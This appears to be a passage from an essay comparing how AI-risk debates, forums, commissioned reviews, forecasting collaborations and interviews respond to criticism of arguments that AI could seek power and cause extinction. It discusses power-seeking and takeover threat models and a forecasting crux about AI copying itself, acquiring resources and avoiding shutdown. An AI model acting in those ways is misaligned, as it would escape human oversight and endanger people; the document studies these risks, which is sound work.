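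The philosopher Justin Biddle has a different objection, that Longino imagines people so open to criticism that they could examine their own beliefs without a community. Eigi replies that even such people could maintain objectivity only in a community. Chalmers's experience supports her. He wanted someone to test his crucial premise, but his openness could not make up for the criticism that his 26 commentators left out.

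The standards also favor some critics over others. In *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, Sample (2023) argues that Longino's account ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism, and that anyone who prescribes rules for knowledge also decides whose word will carry authority. One of Sample's examples is the struggle of AIDS activists in the 1980s to get the medical establishment to believe them. A small example from the AI exchanges is the motorcycle teacher's point about human learners. It bore on a central premise of the argument over normal technology, but the grades for published work do not count it because it appeared in a comment under a blog post.

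## How debates, forums and joint forecasting fare on the same standards

People also argue about AI risk on stage, on web forums, in commissioned reviews, in forecasting projects and in interviews. None of these has a journal editor, but most have some way to present a criticism to the person it concerns, so the 0 to 4 grades for uptake apply to them too. One case of each kind shows what is possible in that venue, but it may not be typical.

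### A debate decided by votes

On 22 June 2023 four scientists met in Toronto to debate the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, who had debated Russell two years earlier. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. In the first vote, 67 percent supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though about 64 percent of the audience still supported it.

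Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show just the net change. The swing would also have been three points if 13 percent had turned against the motion and 10 percent had come around to it. The votes don't show which arguments changed anyone's mind either.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who agreed with the motion, listed five ways in which the speakers talked past each other. LeCun argued that AI was no threat because engineers would make it safe, while his opponents wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would make it safe. Byrnes compared this to asking whether fire threatens a city that has a good fire department. All four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. They also drifted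 into discussing what governments should do. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from bias and misinformation, which is a claim about priorities. Both sides also chose words that made their own camp sound admirable.

The motion is only eight words long, so someone who expects a 5 percent chance of extinction over two centuries could reasonably vote either way. Unlike Chalmers's list of premises, a yes-or-no vote doesn't prompt anyone to say which step of the argument they reject.

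The speakers could still answer each other's premises. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, Tegmark described three routes to extinction: an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person uses AI to kill, or companies and armies that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. LeCun was asked about malicious users and replied that good people, who are more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI. This reply directly addresses Tegmark's second route and scores a 3. It doesn't answer the third, because good people would face the same competitive pressure to hand over decisions.

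Audiences at such events also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk from AI after the event was 70 percent. The estimate was conditional on AI development continuing unimpeded, which partly explains the high figure, but people who attend a talk on such a book are also unrepresentative of other people.

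### Quick corrections and unanswered posts

Forums are much faster than journals. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published early results from a standing panel of AI experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then estimated what share of the panel would pick each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the report presented as the chance of rapid progress.

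On 20 November a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote, for example, may think she is almost certain to win. A co-author of the report had defended the wording and at first did not understand the objection. Another forum member took up the objection, and by 2 December the institute had corrected the report. The correction scores a 4 and took 12 days, compared with 32 months for the full reply to Thorstad on self-improvement.

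The same reader objected, more seriously, that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress, since it had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The author answered that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could choose "slow", and added that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The institute kept the descriptions. The reply addresses the premise, so the reader got a reasoned answer to this objection and a revision in response to the other. None of the institute's larger conclusions depended on the revised wording. The forum corrections to *Rebooting the Singularity* were also mostly about numbers, and concessions like Turner's admission that Ngo had been right about optimal policies are rarer.

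Nobody on a forum has to reply. In December 2021, Carlsmith posted ten reviews of his report on power-seeking AI. The reviews' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of millions, but the post drew only four comments: praise for the format, a request for the exact questions, a reply seconding that request, and a correction to the spelling of Tarsney's name.

Byrnes's post on the debate drew much more discussion. One reader objected that Byrnes had dismissed Mitchell's point about priorities too quickly, since money and attention are limited. Byrnes agreed that there are trade-offs but doubted that Mitchell had reached her view by carefully comparing causes. Another reader, who favored faster AI development, argued that aligning very capable systems would be much easier than most people on the forum believed. Most of the other commenters already shared Byrnes's concern. Forums let anyone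 criticize, which suits Longino's demand for equality of authority, but a professor who doubts the case for catastrophe gains little professionally by joining one.

### Twelve reviewers and their probabilities

The reviews that drew so few comments are a valuable record. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) explains that he wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which asked people from various fields to review a draft. Twelve let him publish their reviews, two anonymously, and he added the last two reviews in 2022 and 2023. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

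The reviewers included Thorstad, Tarsney, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who all later took part in the published exchanges. Others were Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic safety organizations, and Ben Garfinkel, who had co-written the joke paper on super-sized machines. Reviewers were asked for a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows two of these probabilities and the overall risk by 2070.

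| Reviewer | Alignment will be difficult | Humanity will lose its power | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% (given the first premise only) | No separate figure | Above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

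Thorstad's overall figure is about one in five million, and the two premises in the table account for nearly all of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for both and Thorstad's own numbers for the other four, the risk would be about 0.7 percent, higher than Garfinkel's estimate. In his papers, Thorstad explains why he doubts these premises but not how strongly. The product of the six probabilities should not be taken too literally, though. Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that dividing a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, because people tend to underestimate how probable each later step is once the earlier ones have happened.

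Garfinkel's review, published as *Alignment report reviewer questions*, includes Carlsmith's answers in the text. Garfinkel found the part on instrumental convergence the least convincing. He imagined a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on makes a vast number of movements possible, so nearly every goal defined over those movements favors switching it on. Yet a trainer who penalized the car for starting would soon teach it to stay put, and giving it a thousand more speeds would not make the training harder. Thorstad later raised much the same objection to Turner's theorem.

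Garfinkel also described a system that learns never to harm people and never to use a particular fire exit. In a new building, it uses other fire exits but still harms nobody, so it is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith called the example useful and said he needed more clarity in this area. He also thought it might be better to ask directly whether AI systems would seek power, instead of first asking whether they would be misaligned in some way.

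Garfinkel also pointed out that a couch potato understands the world and makes plans without trying to control anyone. Carlsmith did not concede this one. He replied that the same person would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that nobody knows what a couch potato would do if power were as easy to get as it might be for a superintelligent system. He worried most about training that rewards good behavior from a system with bad motives.

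These answers score a 3. Garfinkel also used "planning" throughout to mean improving a system's behavior through simulated experience, while Carlsmith used it to mean choosing actions by predicting their effects. Carlsmith noted the mismatch several times, but only after the review was finished, so some of Garfinkel's objections addressed claims Carlsmith had not made.

The chain of replies went further with a reviewer who thought the report too optimistic. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* includes Carlsmith's replies beside the criticisms, followed by short answers from Soares, which makes it a 4.

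None of this brought Carlsmith closer to the median of the reviewers' twelve estimates, which was about 3 percent. Within about a year he raised his own from roughly 5 percent to more than 10, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, whose median was 1 percent. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat toward them, but not heavily.

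Thorstad's review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Four and a half years after the reviews appeared, he wrote a paper about the lack of one (June 2026).

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and that months of discussion changed few minds. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out what drove this disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, reports the results. They also bear on Scott Alexander's July 2023 suspicion that many participants in the tournament had not had time to absorb unfamiliar arguments.

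| Median of each group | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent over eight weeks | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of valuable cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
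| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and they answered each other in writing and on video calls. That earns a 4, even though the gap between their estimates barely narrowed. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since OpenAI released GPT-4, not to anything a skeptic had told them. Small changes are common in studies of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

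The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only 1.2 points, or about 5 percent.

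Some evidence could still change participants' minds. For example, someone might put the risk at 25 percent and see a one in five chance of a discovery that would lower it to 6.2 percent. If the discovery never comes, their estimate rises to 29.7 percent. At least half of the participants in each group had a question roughly as informative to them as this one. But the concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that changed one group's estimates would often not change the other's. Economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. Participants in the workshop behind the 2025 joint statement also found no near-term question that strongly divided them.

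Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different expectations about when AI will far exceed people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In forming these expectations, skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what has happened to other large animals when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These starting points are background assumptions in Longino's sense, and few journal articles on AI risk state theirs so plainly.

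The study has two limits as evidence about academic skeptics. Nine of its eleven skeptics were generalist forecasters, so it did not test how Thorstad or Mitchell would respond to eight weeks of argument. It also counted an outcome as existential only if humanity went extinct or if, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars. Permanent AI rule over billions of comfortable people would not count, although Carlsmith would call that a catastrophe. The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a wider range of harms and a longer period.

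### What the institute has found since

A journal version of the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The institute also checked 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, so neither group's record is a reason to prefer its view of extinction. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which is compatible with similar overall accuracy because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

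In the expert panel's first report, Murphy and colleagues gave a median chance of 60 percent that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI's model solved one. The experts evidently did not expect this so soon, though a single event can't refute a 60 percent forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Asking for a separate forecast at each speed distinguishes disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it would be at a given speed, which debates tend to mix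 together. If two people accept both figures and consider only slow and rapid progress, but one gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance and the other gives it 75 percent, their overall estimates are 4 and 8 percent, a factor of two apart. The groups in 2023 were answering a different question, but they ended up more than a factor of 150 apart, which suggests that most of their disagreement was not about the speed of progress over the next few years.

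Experts and superforecasters largely agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

The form of a question can affect people's estimates more than any argument. The forum reader who corrected the panel's report also cited an earlier survey on human extinction by the institute. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent, but when it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The panel's author replied that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That problem affects skeptics most, because their estimates of extinction are often very small.

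### Interviews and public warnings

Far more people hear about AI risk from interviews than from forecasting reports. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. Two language models broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third merged the results. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises on which each pair conflicted.

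Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of the basic conflicts but only 29 percent of the premises. Forecasts made up 26 percent of the conflicts and 11 percent of the premises, while claims about current facts made up 19 percent of the conflicts and 39 percent of the premises. Disagreements over values made up 11 percent of the conflicts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

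The adversarial collaboration pointed to similar causes, which makes both findings more credible. The model-based analysis has weaknesses, though. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this checks how well the models broke up the reasoning, not how well they classified the conflicts. The models also had to infer the 43 percent of value judgments that guests left unstated. If they inferred widely accepted values where a guest held unusual ones, they would undercount moral disagreement.

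Koçak and colleagues compare people who mostly never answered each other. An interviewer can partly make up for this by raising an absent opponent's view. In 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had publicly warned that research needed immediate restrictions, The Hub's interviewer asked LeCun what would make him equally worried. LeCun explained that Hinton now expected human-level AI in perhaps 20 years instead of 50 to 100, then denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. No opponent was there to point out that the argument from instrumental convergence requires only goals that power would help achieve, not a desire to dominate. The reply gets a 2 because it explains Hinton's change of mind clearly but leaves that argument unanswered.

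The interviewer also asked LeCun which opposing argument gave him pause. LeCun said that he had thought hard about how to design safe AI and had a possible solution, though nobody had built it or knew whether it worked. He concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The interviewer ended the conversation there, whereas a journal reviewer would have asked for evidence. LeCun did make one checkable prediction, that language models like ChatGPT would disappear by about mid-2028.

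Public statements leave even less room for reasons. Earlier in 2023, Tegmark had led a call, joined by Elon Musk and many researchers, for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. People who sign the same statement want the same policy, but they may want it for very different reasons. Byrnes considered the risk very large and was still weakly against the proposed pause, so a count of signatures would have grouped him with people who saw no danger. A statement can prompt responses, as Hinton's warning did, but its uptake of criticism is 0 unless the signers explain themselves elsewhere.

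### How the venues compare with journals

| Venue | Best uptake in this case | Better than journals | Worse than journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | 3 | Opponents must face each other, and a large public hears both | Speakers can change the subject, and votes reward persuasion |
| Forum | 4 | Anyone can criticize, and corrections take days | Nobody has to answer, and most readers share a view |
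| Commissioned review | 3 with Garfinkel, 4 with Soares | Readers can see the reviews and which premise each reviewer doubts | The sponsor chooses the reviewers, and no editor can require changes |
| Adversarial collaboration | 4 | Opponents have weeks to answer each other and say what would change their minds | Few people can take part, and they may not be the ones who made the arguments |
| Interview | 2 | Speakers explain their views plainly to a wide audience | An absent opponent cannot correct them |
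| Public statement | 0 | It shows quickly how many people support a demand | It gives few reasons and cannot reply |

Only the adversarial collaboration, among these formats, made answering an opponent part of the work. A journal editor can require an author to answer reviewers, but not a critic who writes after publication. Journals also keep most reviews secret, so readers miss objections as detailed as Garfinkel's.

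However, journals are easier to search, and other scholars are more likely to build on what they find there. Three years before Thorstad's working paper on the power-seeking theorems, Garfinkel used the toy car example to make his point about training, but he did so in a document linked from a forum post, where few philosophers would have come across it.
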